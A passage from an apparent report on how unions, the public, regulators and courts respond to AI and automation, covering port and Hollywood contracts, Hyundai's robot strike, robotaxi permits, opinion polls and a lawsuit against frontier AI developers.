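Dockworkers on the other side of the country belong to a different union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA). It began its latest negotiations by refusing to accept automation or semi-automation on any terms, according to The Maritime Executive's *ILA Members Ratify 6-Year Contract with Accommodations for Technology*. In October 2024, 45,000 of its members struck for three days. The strike raised shipping prices and left cargo waiting at 36 ports, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell.

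The strikers went back to work after winning a 62% raise over six years, on condition that the union and the employers settle their dispute over automation by January 15, 2025. They settled it a week early. President-elect Donald Trump had met the union's leaders in December and spoken out against port automation, so the employers may have doubted that the federal government would side with them in a second strike.

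The longshore contract rules out equipment that is "devoid of human interaction", according to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*. The union and the employers have to agree on any other new technology, and an arbitrator decides if they can't. Fortune (2025), citing a person familiar with the talks, reported that ports gained more freedom to modernize but must hire new workers when they do. The machines at issue include semi-automated cranes that run on rails.

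ILA president Harold Daggett overstated the contract's terms when he said it gave "full protections against automation", because it allows semi-automation. Even so, nearly 99% of the members who voted approved it in February 2025. The contract covers 24,000 container workers at 14 ports, according to FreightWaves' *ILA members overwhelmingly approve new contract covering East, Gulf coast ports*.

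The contract runs until September 30, 2030. The settlement text, published by the employers' group USMX (2025), keeps the 2018 contract's terms in force except where the new contract changes them, and requires employers to train union members on new equipment. Employers can therefore bring in more machines before 2030, but they must negotiate or arbitrate each introduction separately.

### Hollywood writers and actors

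Screenwriters worried about their fees as well as their jobs. A studio pays much less for revising a script than for writing one, so it could have an AI model produce a poor first draft and then hire a writer at the lower rate to fix it. *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* (2023) describes this fear and quotes Mike Schur, a television writer on the union's bargaining committee, who thought studios might decide before the next negotiations in 2026 that they didn't need writers at all.

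The contract that ended the writers' 2023 strike removed the incentive to produce cheap drafts with AI. If a company gives a writer an AI-generated screenplay, it must pay that person as the first writer. It must also disclose that the material came from AI, and it can't require writers to use AI software, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Writers Guild of America. Writers may use AI themselves if the company consents. The contract protects what a writer earns for a script but doesn't require studios to commission as many scripts as before.

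Studios still needed writers in 2026, and the next contract passed without a strike. Members of the writers' guild ratified it on April 24, and it lasts until May 2030. The new AI terms are modest. Companies must notify the guild if they license writers' work to train a commercial AI system, and the guild can ask to discuss the license, including any payment to writers. The guild won neither a guaranteed share of the money nor a right to refuse the license.

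The guild also had other problems. Its summary of the contract describes a shrinking industry with fewer jobs, and a health fund strained by rising medical costs. Companies agreed to put an extra $280 million into that fund. A union that needs to rescue its members' health insurance has less bargaining power left for AI, and writers who have seen jobs disappear may be less willing to strike again.

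The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, focused on "synthetic performers", AI-generated characters that do not copy a particular actor. Producers agreed not to put one in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value". They must first notify the union and bargain with it. If they fail to agree, the union can seek damages that may exceed what a human actor would have earned, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*. If damages were capped at an actor's pay, a studio would have little to lose by breaking the rule.

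However, the contract does not define "significant additional value", according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. An arbitrator could decide that a lower budget counts, or that only an effect no human could perform counts. Neither side can know how strong the clause is until someone tests it.

*Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (Dalton, 2026) reports that only about 19% of eligible members took part in the June 4 vote, after negotiations in which a strike never seemed likely. The studios had asked for a four-year term instead of the usual three because they wanted stability. *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts* (Ray, 2026) reports that members also ratified contracts for television animation in late October.

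AI has continued to spread in Hollywood under these contracts. Asharq Al-Awsat's *A Once Wary Hollywood Slowly Warms to AI* (2026) describes studios forming partnerships with AI start-ups and using the technology more openly. A *Los Angeles Times* count, cited in Bahamonde's *La inteligencia artificial irrumpe en Hollywood* (2026), found that almost 30 of 250 vacancies at the major studios in late June involved AI. The New York Sun's *AI ‘Actor’ Tilly Norwood to Lead First Feature Film* reports that the makers of Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actor", announced in July that it would lead a feature film. The union replied that audiences weren't interested. The contracts seem to have had much more effect on what studios owe people when they use AI than on whether they use it.

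### Hyundai's humanoid robots

Hyundai Motor Group plans to put Atlas, a humanoid robot made by its subsidiary Boston Dynamics, to work in its factories, starting with a plant in the US state of Georgia in 2028. In January 2026 the company's South Korean union warned that "not a single robot" could enter a workplace without its agreement, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor union warns against humanoid robot deployment* (2026).

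The union then added guaranteed employment and working conditions related to AI to its demands in the annual wage negotiations. More than 86% of its roughly 40,000 members voted to authorize a strike (Lee, 2026, *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*). On July 15, workers at the Ulsan plant began a partial strike. *Hyundai Motor workers stage first-ever strike over introduction of humanoid robot* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2026) describes it as the first in the car industry over humanoid robots. In August, the workers held their first full-day strike in ten years.

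Besides the Atlas robots, the two sides disagreed about basic pay, bonuses, the retirement age and the reinstatement of dismissed workers, so nobody can say how long the union would have held out over the robots alone.

Each union member struck for a total of 60 hours. Hyundai lost production of about 55,200 vehicles and more than 2.3 trillion won (roughly $1.6 billion) in sales, according to the estimate in The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026). The company put the figure at more than 1 trillion won. Lost sales are not the same as lost profit, and Hyundai hopes to make up some of the production.

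Still, the union won little on robots. Hyundai promised to share its progress on new technologies and work with employees on how to respond to them, according to *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* (Lee, 2026). It also agreed to hire 500 technical workers in South Korea over two years. Those hires equal little more than 1% of the union's membership, and the group had announced plans for 25,000 Atlas robots. None of the reported terms gives the union the veto it claimed in January.

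Members did much better on pay. They each received a raise, bonuses and shares that the union valued at around 40 million won. The company also dropped ten legal actions for damages against the union. The US edition of the South Korean newspaper Herald Economy (2026) reported that 61.55% of those voting accepted the deal on August 31. It is hard to tell whether the other 38% wanted more money or better protection from robots.

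### A bank's voice bot

The smallest of these disputes ended in the clearest reversal. In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs, saying its new AI "voice bot" had reduced the number of calls staff had to handle.

Staff knew this was wrong. According to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, calls were increasing, and the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer calls. The union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, complaining that the bank would not be open about call volumes.

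In August the bank gave in, conceding that its assessment had been mistaken and that "the roles were not redundant", according to HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*. It apologized and let the employees choose between keeping their jobs, moving to other roles in the bank and leaving. The word "redundant" matters because, in Australian law, a redundancy is genuine only if the employer no longer needs anyone to do the job, and a bank that is paying overtime for the same work would struggle to argue that.

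Nobody had to strike, and no contract clause on AI was involved. But the bank reversed only the job cuts and kept using the bot. Information Age's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error* quotes the bank's earlier statement that "some roles and work can change" because of technology. If the bot had worked as well as the bank first claimed, the same law would probably have allowed the cuts.

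### What gives workers leverage

These agreements differ most in what happens when an employer wants a machine and the workers don't.

| Workers | Effect of their last major stoppage | If the two sides disagree about a machine |
|---|---|---|
| East and Gulf Coast dockworkers, 2025 | Cargo backed up at 36 ports within three days | An arbitrator decides, and full automation is ruled out |
| Actors, 2026 | Stopped productions for months in 2023 | The union can seek damages for a synthetic performer |
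| Writers, 2026 | Stopped scriptwriting for months in 2023 | The studio can use AI, but not to cut a writer's fee |
| Hyundai workers, 2026 | 55,200 vehicles lost | The company consults and then decides |
| Commonwealth Bank staff, 2025 | None | The bank decides, but must be able to justify redundancies |

The dockworkers at the top of the table have leverage because most imported goods, including parts that factories need, have to pass through a port. A few thousand dockworkers can therefore hold up business for millions of people, and the pressure on their employers builds within days. Strikes by actors and writers take longer to hurt studios, which have finished films to release and old ones to stream.

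Controlling a bottleneck gives workers little leverage if half of them keep working during a strike. Their leverage also depends on union density, the share of workers who belong to a union, and on whether members will act together. About 79% of Hyundai's union members voted on their deal, compared with 19% of the actors on theirs. The actors' low turnout would not have worried the studios, though it may only mean that the actors expected the deal to pass.

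Strikers also have to be hard to replace, and AI could change this faster than anything else in the table. A studio with convincing digital copies of its cast could finish a film during an actors' strike. The actors' 2026 contract forbids this and requires producers to have a business reason before they scan an actor, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios*. The ban on using copies during a strike may matter more than the clause on synthetic performers, because the union would need an effective strike to defend everything else. Call center workers have no such protection, and if the 45 at Commonwealth Bank had gone on strike, the voice bot would have kept answering calls.

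Finally, workers can bargain more easily over automation they can see. A humanoid robot or a driverless crane arrives on a particular day, and workers can picture it doing their job. An AI model inside office software may take over tasks gradually, without any single event that would prompt a strike. Commonwealth Bank made its automation visible by naming the bot as the reason for the cuts, which gave staff a claim they could check. Having seen this, another employer might blame a "restructuring" instead. Clauses that require notice, like those in the writers' contract, force companies to disclose uses of AI that would otherwise go unnoticed.

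The Hyundai dispute suggests that workers' bargaining power also depends on where the machine is deployed. The union had a large, organized membership, the robot was very visible, and the strike was expensive, but Hyundai will deploy Atlas first in Georgia, outside the union's reach. Workers have much less power over a machine that enters somebody else's workplace. Similarly, a data center refused in one place can be moved to another, although Hyundai did not need to be refused first.

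A handful of disputes can't show which of these conditions matters most, especially since the dockworkers had nearly all of them at once.

### Work that few people are organized to defend

Customer service, freelance writing and entry-level programming are exposed to AI, and in most countries few workers in these jobs belong to a union. They also rarely control a bottleneck, since a company can send calls to another center or buy articles from another writer. If workers' leverage depends on the conditions above, firms should be able to automate these jobs with little open conflict.

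Employers may be able to cut call center jobs without dismissing anyone, because staff tend to leave quickly. If a center with 1,000 workers loses 30% of them each year and hires no replacements, it will have 343 left after three years. A tribunal would have no redundancies to examine, and workers would have no announcement to organize against. Commonwealth Bank's staff won because the bank declared specific jobs redundant while it still needed people to do them. They would have found it much harder to challenge a slower reduction through unfilled vacancies.

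Freelance writers are not legally employees, so a client who switches to AI can stop sending them work, perhaps without saying why. Hollywood screenwriters also move from one short project to the next, but they have a union that negotiates with all the major studios at once. A freelance copywriter usually negotiates with each client alone, and American freelancers who jointly set their rates may break competition law.

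People who have not been hired yet have the least leverage over the automation of entry-level programming. They can't strike or vote alongside colleagues. Experienced programmers may even benefit from an AI system that does a junior's work. Unions could demand a minimum number of trainees, and Hyundai's promise of 500 recruits shows that they sometimes bargain for newcomers, but someone already working at the firm has to make the demand.

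The absence of strikes in these occupations may only mean that workers have no good way to object, as with the poor or divided communities near some mines, so it is not evidence that they accept AI.

### Whether unions slow AI down

The disputes do not show how much unions slow AI across a whole economy. They made the news because workers fought, so they have the same bias as the catalogs of mining conflicts. A better test would compare unionized and nonunion firms that are otherwise similar, before and after a particular AI tool became available. The firms would need to be similar because unions are strong in ports and car plants and weak in many of the offices where AI is easiest to introduce. The test would also include works councils, the elected bodies that employers in Germany and some other countries must consult about certain changes.

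Bargaining could either slow automation or speed it up. Bargaining takes time, and a job guarantee makes a machine less profitable. But employees who know they won't lose their jobs to a system may be more willing to use it and report its mistakes. The West Coast agreement of 1960 sped up mechanization because the union could secure its members' consent.

Hollywood's disputes give some support to the prediction that workers will resist an AI system less when they have a real say in how it is introduced. The writers' 2023 contract included regular meetings about how companies use AI, and the next negotiations were peaceful. Jackson Lewis' *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks*, written for employers, finds that AI has become an established subject of bargaining in the industry. In 2026, the directors' union also won employer-paid training and more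 authority over AI-generated footage.

The port dispute fits the prediction poorly. Contract language protected East Coast dockworkers from some kinds of automation before 2024, but they still threatened a second strike over semi-automated cranes. They may have wanted a say so they could stop the machines. Hyundai's workers accepted a large payment and a weak promise of consultation. Money seems to matter more in these disputes than job promises did in the Australian mining experiment.

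### Who pays for the protection

Economists have long objected that such clauses protect a union's current members at everyone else's expense. Consumers pay more if a port needs more workers per container, and young people find fewer jobs if high labor costs lead employers to hire less. The 1960 agreement fits this criticism because its guarantee expressly excluded anyone who came later.

Air Freight News argues that West Coast ports gained enormously from accepting machines in the 1960s, and that East and Gulf Coast ports missed a similar gain by resisting them. The comparison is weaker than it seems because the article itself attributes the West Coast boom to Asian trade, and ships from Asia would have favored Pacific ports whatever New York's dockworkers did.

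Unions reply that involving workers makes new technology work better for everybody. The ITF, an international federation of transport unions, claimed that the East Coast port deal would make supply chains stronger and fairer, though it had an obvious interest in saying so. The Commonwealth Bank case is more convincing because the bank admitted the error its staff had pointed out. If the cuts had gone ahead, customers would have waited longer on the phone.

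Protecting workers can also cost little compared with what automation saves. The 1960 fund came to about 15% of FoundSF's estimate of the industry's savings, which left most of the savings to shipowners and possibly their customers. The objection is stronger against the newer port contract, which bans full automation. The ban gives up the savings from full automation altogether, while paying displaced workers would let society use the machines and compensate the people they harm.

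The recent deals treat future workers somewhat better than the old one did. East Coast ports must hire when they bring in new technology, and Hyundai must recruit. But union members negotiated these terms for their own reasons, and a promise to hire 500 people by 2028 doesn't help someone who starts looking for work in 2035. The critics are right that nobody in the negotiations represents that person. Without a union, though, nobody would represent them either, and the employer would have no reason to share the savings with them.

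### How employees differ from neighbors

A union can give consent in a form that both sides recognize, which a community near a mine or data center usually can't. People can argue about whether a project has a social license without settling it, but Hyundai's workers held a vote and published the count. Their union can also bind its members to the result. The West Coast dockworkers agreed to lose money for every day they stopped work, whereas a developer that pays one group of residents can still be sued by another.

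Employees also get a new chance to object to automation every few years, when their union contract expires, even if the machine is already running. Opponents of a mine or a data center lose most of their power once construction starts. Workers can also time a strike for the launch of a new model or the busiest shipping season.

Workers depend on the company they are fighting. Residents can turn away a data center and carry on as before, but dockworkers whose resistance diverts cargo to another coast lose their own wages. This is probably why unions often settle for money and guarantees. Workers' leverage comes from their labor, which automation is meant to make unnecessary, whereas a town's land and water don't become less useful to a developer as AI improves.

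Workers bargain with their employer, which is seldom the company that built the AI, so if one employer agrees to strict limits on AI, the developer loses only some sales. Workers have even less leverage when a company using AI competes with their employer. Taxi drivers can't strike against a robotaxi company that never employed them, so their unions have to ask public officials for restrictions.

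## When public disapproval becomes a limit on deployment

Like taxi drivers, people who neither live near a planned data center nor work for a company that is introducing AI can influence it mostly through public officials. They can complain to a pollster, stop using a product, or vote. Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, but most uses of it have spread without any official having to approve them.

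### Unease and use have grown together

The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 American adults in late September 2026. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said too quickly. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten adults thought it very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. Only about half said so about promoting innovation.

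OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reported 1.2 billion weekly users. In Ipsos polls, the share of Americans who never use AI tools fell from 26% to 17%, and the share who use them often rose from 17% to 24%.

Ipsos also found that 66% of Americans think AI is moving too fast, but 76% think people just need to keep up with it. A person can hold both views. For example, a copywriter who would vote to slow AI down may still use it because clients can compare her prices with those of writers who use it. Her use of AI doesn't show that she accepts it, and giving it up would hurt her much more than it would hurt the developer. If a million people stopped using OpenAI's products in protest, the company would lose less than 0.1% of its weekly users.

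Saying that AI is moving "too fast" can also be a weak complaint. In an earlier Ipsos survey, 80% of Americans said the world in general was changing too fast, so some of the people who say it about AI would probably say it about most things.

Better evidence that AI itself has lost acceptance comes from Switzerland. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) compares answers to the same questions from about 1,500 people in early 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and a similar number in the summer of 2023. The share of answers calling AI "not acceptable at all" for making decisions rose from 23% to 30%, and support for leaving decisions entirely to humans rose from 18% to 26%. Acceptance fell significantly in four of the seven situations. The researchers can't prove that ChatGPT caused the change, but greater familiarity with AI clearly did not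 make people more willing to let it make decisions about them.

Opinion outside the United States depends heavily on the question asked. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) presents a Pew survey of 37 countries. In the median country, 46% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years and 9% expected it to add jobs, according to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026). South Koreans and Australians were the most likely to expect job losses, at 76%, followed by Americans at 71%. Pew Research Center found that the American figure was 64% in 2024.

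Gallup also polled 37 countries, and in 34 of them more adults felt positive about AI than negative (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). In 25 countries, most of the adults who knew about AI expected it to improve their daily lives. People can like what a chatbot does for them and still expect it to put other people out of work.

Surveys compiled by Stanford HAI (2026) show the most optimism about AI in Southeast Asia and the most skepticism in North America and Europe. If public disapproval limits deployment, it will therefore probably do so first in rich Western countries, where AI companies also have many of their best customers.

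### Do threatened workers want automation slowed?

People seem to worry much more about AI taking jobs in general than about it taking their own. In a YouGov survey of Western countries, 45% to 66% of people, depending on the country, expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates, but only 16% to 27% of workers were worried about their current job. People probably oppose automation more strongly when they personally have more to lose, as they do with mines.

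Telling workers that automation threatens jobs may not be enough to change their politics. For *No Rage Against the Machines*, the political scientist Baobao Zhang ran three survey experiments in which she told American workers about the effects of automation on jobs. The information convinced them that automation threatened American jobs but did not change what they wanted the government to do about welfare, immigration or trade.

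In *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences*, Gallego, Kuo and colleagues (2022) asked workers in Spain about slowing technological change and about compensating the people it harms. Most of the workers thought new technology was good for their workplace. The minority who feared being replaced were not much more likely than others to want compensation, but they did favor policies to slow the technology down.

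The two studies disagree less than they appear to. Neither found that the threat of automation makes people demand much more help from the welfare state. The Spanish study found a demand to slow new technology down, which Zhang's questions on welfare, immigration and trade could not have picked up. Its evidence about causes is weaker, though, since people who dislike new technology may both fear for their jobs and want to slow it down. Both studies predate current AI systems, and people who have watched an AI model do their work may react differently from people who read about automation in a survey.

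### What politicians say about AI and work

Few politicians are offering to slow automation, even if workers want it. For *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1,514,950 speeches made in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They searched for words related to AI and automation, which left 19,411 speeches, and then used a language model to pick out the 5,317 that connected AI to work. The model also recorded whether each speaker described AI as a threat or an opportunity, and what the speaker wanted done. The researchers withheld the speaker's party from the model. In a check of 538 speeches, the model and a human coder agreed 98% of the time on whether a speech was about AI and work, and somewhat less often on what the speaker wanted.

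When politicians discussed AI and work, 55.2% of the responses they mentioned involved enabling or investing in AI, 21.8% regulating or restricting it, and 20.6% training workers. Only 2.3% involved compensation, such as unemployment insurance, a basic income or shorter working hours. Speeches about AI and work were rare, though they rose from about 0.2% of all speeches in 2023 to just under 0.6% in early 2026. These two percentages are estimates, made by multiplying two of the study's figures.

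The 21.8% figure overstates support for restriction. Within that category, 36% of responses were about copyright and the protection of creative work and the media, and 24% were about regulation designed not to hinder innovation. Another 27% were about safeguards against job losses, and 13% were about rules on human oversight and on software that manages workers. These last two topics, which concern shielding workers from AI by regulating it, made up only about 9% of all responses. Copyright may be the largest topic because writers, musicians and publishers already had organizations and laws to defend, while most office workers had neither.

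The parties differ mainly in how they describe AI.

| Party family | AI's effect on work | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| Radical left | A threat, in about nine of ten speeches that took a view | Regulation and restriction |
| Green | More often a threat | Regulation and enablement about equally |
| Social democratic | A threat and an opportunity about equally | Enablement |
| Liberal, conservative and Christian democratic | Mostly an opportunity | Enablement |
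| Radical right | Mostly an opportunity | Enablement |

Radical-right politicians talk about AI much as conservatives do, stressing national strength and the danger of falling behind. This is surprising because earlier research had found that workers at risk from automation are more likely to vote for the radical right, so its politicians could have presented AI as one more thing that elites are doing to ordinary workers. Parties in government were more favorable to AI than parties in opposition, so a party that campaigns against automation may soften its position once it is in office.

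American legislators strongly tended to describe AI as an opportunity, although Americans are among the most pessimistic people in the world about AI and jobs. Chueri and Törnberg do not call this a failure of representation, because the speeches and opinion surveys cover different countries and years. Their data also end in April 2026, before most of the year's fights over data centers, and cover speeches rather than laws. Still, in most of these countries, a voter who wants automation slowed would have trouble finding a large party that promises to do so.

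### Robotaxis and permission that officials can take back

Robotaxis, or driverless taxis, are the clearest example of an AI use that needs continuing permission. In California they need permits from both the Department of Motor Vehicles and the Public Utilities Commission. In August 2023 the commission allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. City officials had objected that the cars got in the way of fire engines, but the city had no power to refuse the cars. Some residents had begun disabling them by putting traffic cones on their hoods.

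On October 2, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later the Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that Cruise employees had played a video of the crash for regulators over a poor internet connection and had not pointed out the dragging.

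Cruise soon stopped driverless operations across the country. Its chief executive resigned in November 2023, and in December 2024 its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business after spending more than $10 billion on it. As at the San Cristobal mine, the company did itself the most damage by appearing to mislead people. Another driver had started the crash, and the suspension might have been much shorter if Cruise had fully described what happened on the first day.

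The suspension ended one company's business, but the technology stayed in use because Waymo kept its permits and took over the market. By November 2026 its cars were giving more than half a million rides a week, Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). The article also reported Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, in which its cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries than human drivers would have had in comparable driving.

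Despite that record, California's regulators barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, 2026. Several had driven into a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and that the cars had hit nothing. It then stopped driverless freeway trips nationwide, so California's decision also affected passengers in other states. Later that month, Waymo issued two safety recalls, according to Carscoops.

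The state's decision to bar Waymo's cars from freeways but leave them on city streets, where the evidence for them was strongest, seems fairly well matched to the problem. The decision can look irrational next to the injury figures, since it may put some passengers back into cars with human drivers. But those figures average over all of Waymo's driving, so they are weak evidence about freeway safety if most of the miles were on city streets. A car that ignores the highway patrol could also cause a rare but very serious crash, which a good record on ordinary injuries would not rule out.

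In both years, a specific incident prompted the regulators to act. Public hostility to robotaxis in San Francisco had been growing for months before October 2023, while the state was still expanding the companies' permits. Hostility may have made the regulators act faster once they had a reason, but there is no way to check this without knowing what they would have done in a friendlier city.

### The campaign for human operators

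Drivers' unions want officials to require a human in the vehicle. In 2023 the Teamsters, a large American union with many truck drivers as members, backed a California bill that would have required a trained human operator in every heavy autonomous truck. The legislature passed it by a wide margin, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying the state's regulators already had enough authority. He vetoed a similar bill the next year.

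The unions have done better where companies still need permission to start. In early 2026 Governor Hochul of New York proposed allowing commercial robotaxis outside New York City. Taxi drivers and transport unions opposed the plan, and she withdrew it in February because it lacked support in the legislature. The unions in New York only had to keep an existing restriction in place, while winning in California required persuading the governor to sign a new one.

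A rule requiring a human operator would remove most of the reason to automate, because the company would have to pay for the driver as well as the machine. The unions usually defend such rules on safety grounds. That argument was fairly strong after the Cruise crash but is harder to make about Waymo's robotaxis now, unless the company's figures are badly wrong. It may be stronger for heavy trucks, which can do more damage and have a shorter driverless record. The argument about jobs doesn't depend on crash statistics. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that he could picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate around the clock, and that his main worry about AI was losing jobs, including his own.

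### What office software lacks

A robotaxi drives past people who never chose to use it. They can see which company runs it and film it when it goes wrong. The company needs a permit and has to report crashes, so a regulator has a reason to watch it and can suspend the permit. After a suspension, the company can't easily keep running the cars in secret.

An employer usually doesn't need a permit to start using AI to screen applicants or answer customers. Outsiders may not know about it, and an applicant the software rejects sees only a rejection. An official who wanted to stop the employer would first have to find a law that applies or persuade a legislature to pass one.

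Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to publish audits that check certain automated hiring tools for bias by race and sex. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found audits from 18. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, because it lets employers decide for themselves whether their software is covered. But if a city can't tell who is using a tool, it will struggle to restrict that tool even when many voters want it to.

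### A national moratorium and the midterm elections

In October 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders released a report warning that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. A few months later, as Chueri and Törnberg note, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for a federal moratorium on new AI data centers. Targeting data centers over concerns about jobs makes political sense, since Congress can order builders to stop work on a data center and has no similar way to stop thousands of employers from using software. But a moratorium is an imprecise remedy, because employers could go on automating jobs with existing data centers.

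Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026. President Trump opposes slowing AI down because he thinks China would gain an advantage. Overriding his veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted. A national limit therefore needs much broader agreement than a town's moratorium, which may need only a few votes on a council.

Data centers featured in major races in the November 2026 midterms, and opponents won nearly all the local ballot questions about them. What voters wanted done about AI as a whole is less clear. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, but that did not make AI a strong issue for the Democrats. Labow reports that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. A voter who is unhappy about AI but trusts neither party on it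 will probably choose a candidate for some other reason.

Investors thought the Democrats' victory in the midterms could matter. When technology shares fell sharply two days after the vote, Reuters listed a possible slowdown in data center construction among investors' worries, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026). Investors were also worried about how companies would finance AI and whether the spending would pay off, so the fall does not show how much the election will constrain AI developers.

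### The lawsuit of November 12

Opponents of AI can also ask a court for a limit that Congress has not passed. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced AI models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

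A lawsuit doesn't need majority support, so the groups can sue even though the public trusts neither political party on AI. But under California's main unfair competition law, private plaintiffs must show that the practice cost them money or property. In 2023 the state's supreme court accepted staff time that a doctors' association had spent responding to an insurer's policy as such a loss, which may help the nonprofits. They would still have to convince a judge that building a powerful model is an unfair business practice, and that a court rather than a legislature should stop it.

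The leaders' warnings help the plaintiffs because the companies can hardly dismiss them as the fears of people who don't understand AI. But a company could reply that it gave the warnings to ask for regulation, and that stopping five American developers would leave foreign ones free to continue. A complete halt seems unlikely, though a narrower ruling, or documents the companies have to hand over during the case, could still matter.

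### What makes disapproval binding

Public disapproval seems to limit deployment when four conditions are met. The target has to be visible, so that people know what to blame and officials know what to stop. An official must have the power to refuse it. An organized group has to keep pressing after other people lose interest. And enough of the public has to be following the issue that the official would face consequences for doing nothing.

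| Case | Visible target | Official with power to refuse | Organized opponents | Public attention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, 2023 | Yes | State agencies | City officials, activists | High after the crash | Permits suspended |
| Driverless trucks in California, 2023 | Few on the road | Legislature and governor together | Teamsters | Modest | Bill vetoed |
| Robotaxis in New York, 2026 | Not yet | Governor and legislature | Drivers, unions | Modest | Proposal withdrawn |
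| National data center moratorium, 2026 | Yes | Congress and president together | Hundreds of local groups | High | Not passed |
| AI in office software | Rarely | Often nobody | Few | Low for any one product | Spreads freely |

These few prominent cases can't show how much each condition adds, but they suggest that it matters who has to act. Cruise lost its permits because one agency could suspend them on its own. The truck bill and the national moratorium each needed several people to agree, and in each case one of them opposed it.

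The prediction that distrust alone would not slow deployment has held up fairly well. Americans grew more worried about AI and jobs between 2024 and 2026, but companies kept releasing products to more users. Some AI company leaders have called for a slowdown, but Ortutay and Sanders describe them as wanting time for regulation to catch up, which is a different reason from public disapproval.

ChatGPT's suspension in Italy does not fit the four conditions. On March 31, 2023, the country's data protection authority announced that it had ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. The regulator cited a recent data leak, the lack of a legal basis for collecting people's data to train the model, and the lack of age checks. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks and restored access after adding an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data.

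ChatGPT was famous, but it was software with no permit and no physical presence in Italy. No large movement had asked for the suspension, and the deputy prime minister, Matteo Salvini, criticized it. The authority could still act because it already had power over the use of personal data by any product. So only one of the four conditions, an official with the power to refuse, looks close to necessary. The others mainly affect whether the official uses that power, and a determined official may not need them.

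The Italian order also shows how easily users can get around a limit on software. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, found that the output of Italian programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days after the order and then recovered. Over the same period, Italians' use of tools that hide a user's location increased. Passengers in San Francisco had no similar way to get a Cruise car after the state suspended the company's permits.

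## How developers respond to opposition

Companies under public pressure sometimes do more than the law requires. Some of the best evidence comes from pulp mills, which turn wood into the raw material for paper and used to pollute rivers and give off smells that bothered their neighbors. In *Social Licence and Environmental Protection*, Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton (2002) compared 14 mills in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The mills had different neighbors but faced similar technical problems, because they all made bleached pulp by the same process. The researchers conducted about 70 interviews with managers, regulators, activists and others who knew the mills.

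On average, the mills discharged 37% of the water pollution their permits allowed. One spent $13 million on an odor control system that no law required, because residents minded the smell most. Complaints there fell from more than 300 a year to about 50. At another company, head office staff said nobody senior had taken the environment seriously until Greenpeace activists climbed the corporate tower and hung a banner from it.

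The law often strengthened this pressure. New Zealand gave individuals the right to challenge changes to a mill's permit, and managers began listening to residents who could now hold up a project for years. In British Columbia, a campaign against dioxin, a toxic by-product of chlorine bleaching, led to much stricter rules.

Visibility also affected how much mills polluted. Gunningham and colleagues compared two mills in the same American state, under the same regulations. The cleaner one stood on a city's waterfront, in view of downtown offices and several environmental groups. The dirtier one was the main employer in a remote company town. Its owner was more profitable than most in the study, so a lack of money probably doesn't explain the difference.

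There were limits to what the mills would do voluntarily. The paper company Champion spent $330 million on one mill in North Carolina and cut its chlorinated pollution far below what regulators later required. The spending left the mill with much higher capital costs than its competitors, and Champion sold it after pulp prices fell. A Canadian mill ignored complaints about unsightly waste on a riverbank because it judged that the residents could not hurt it.

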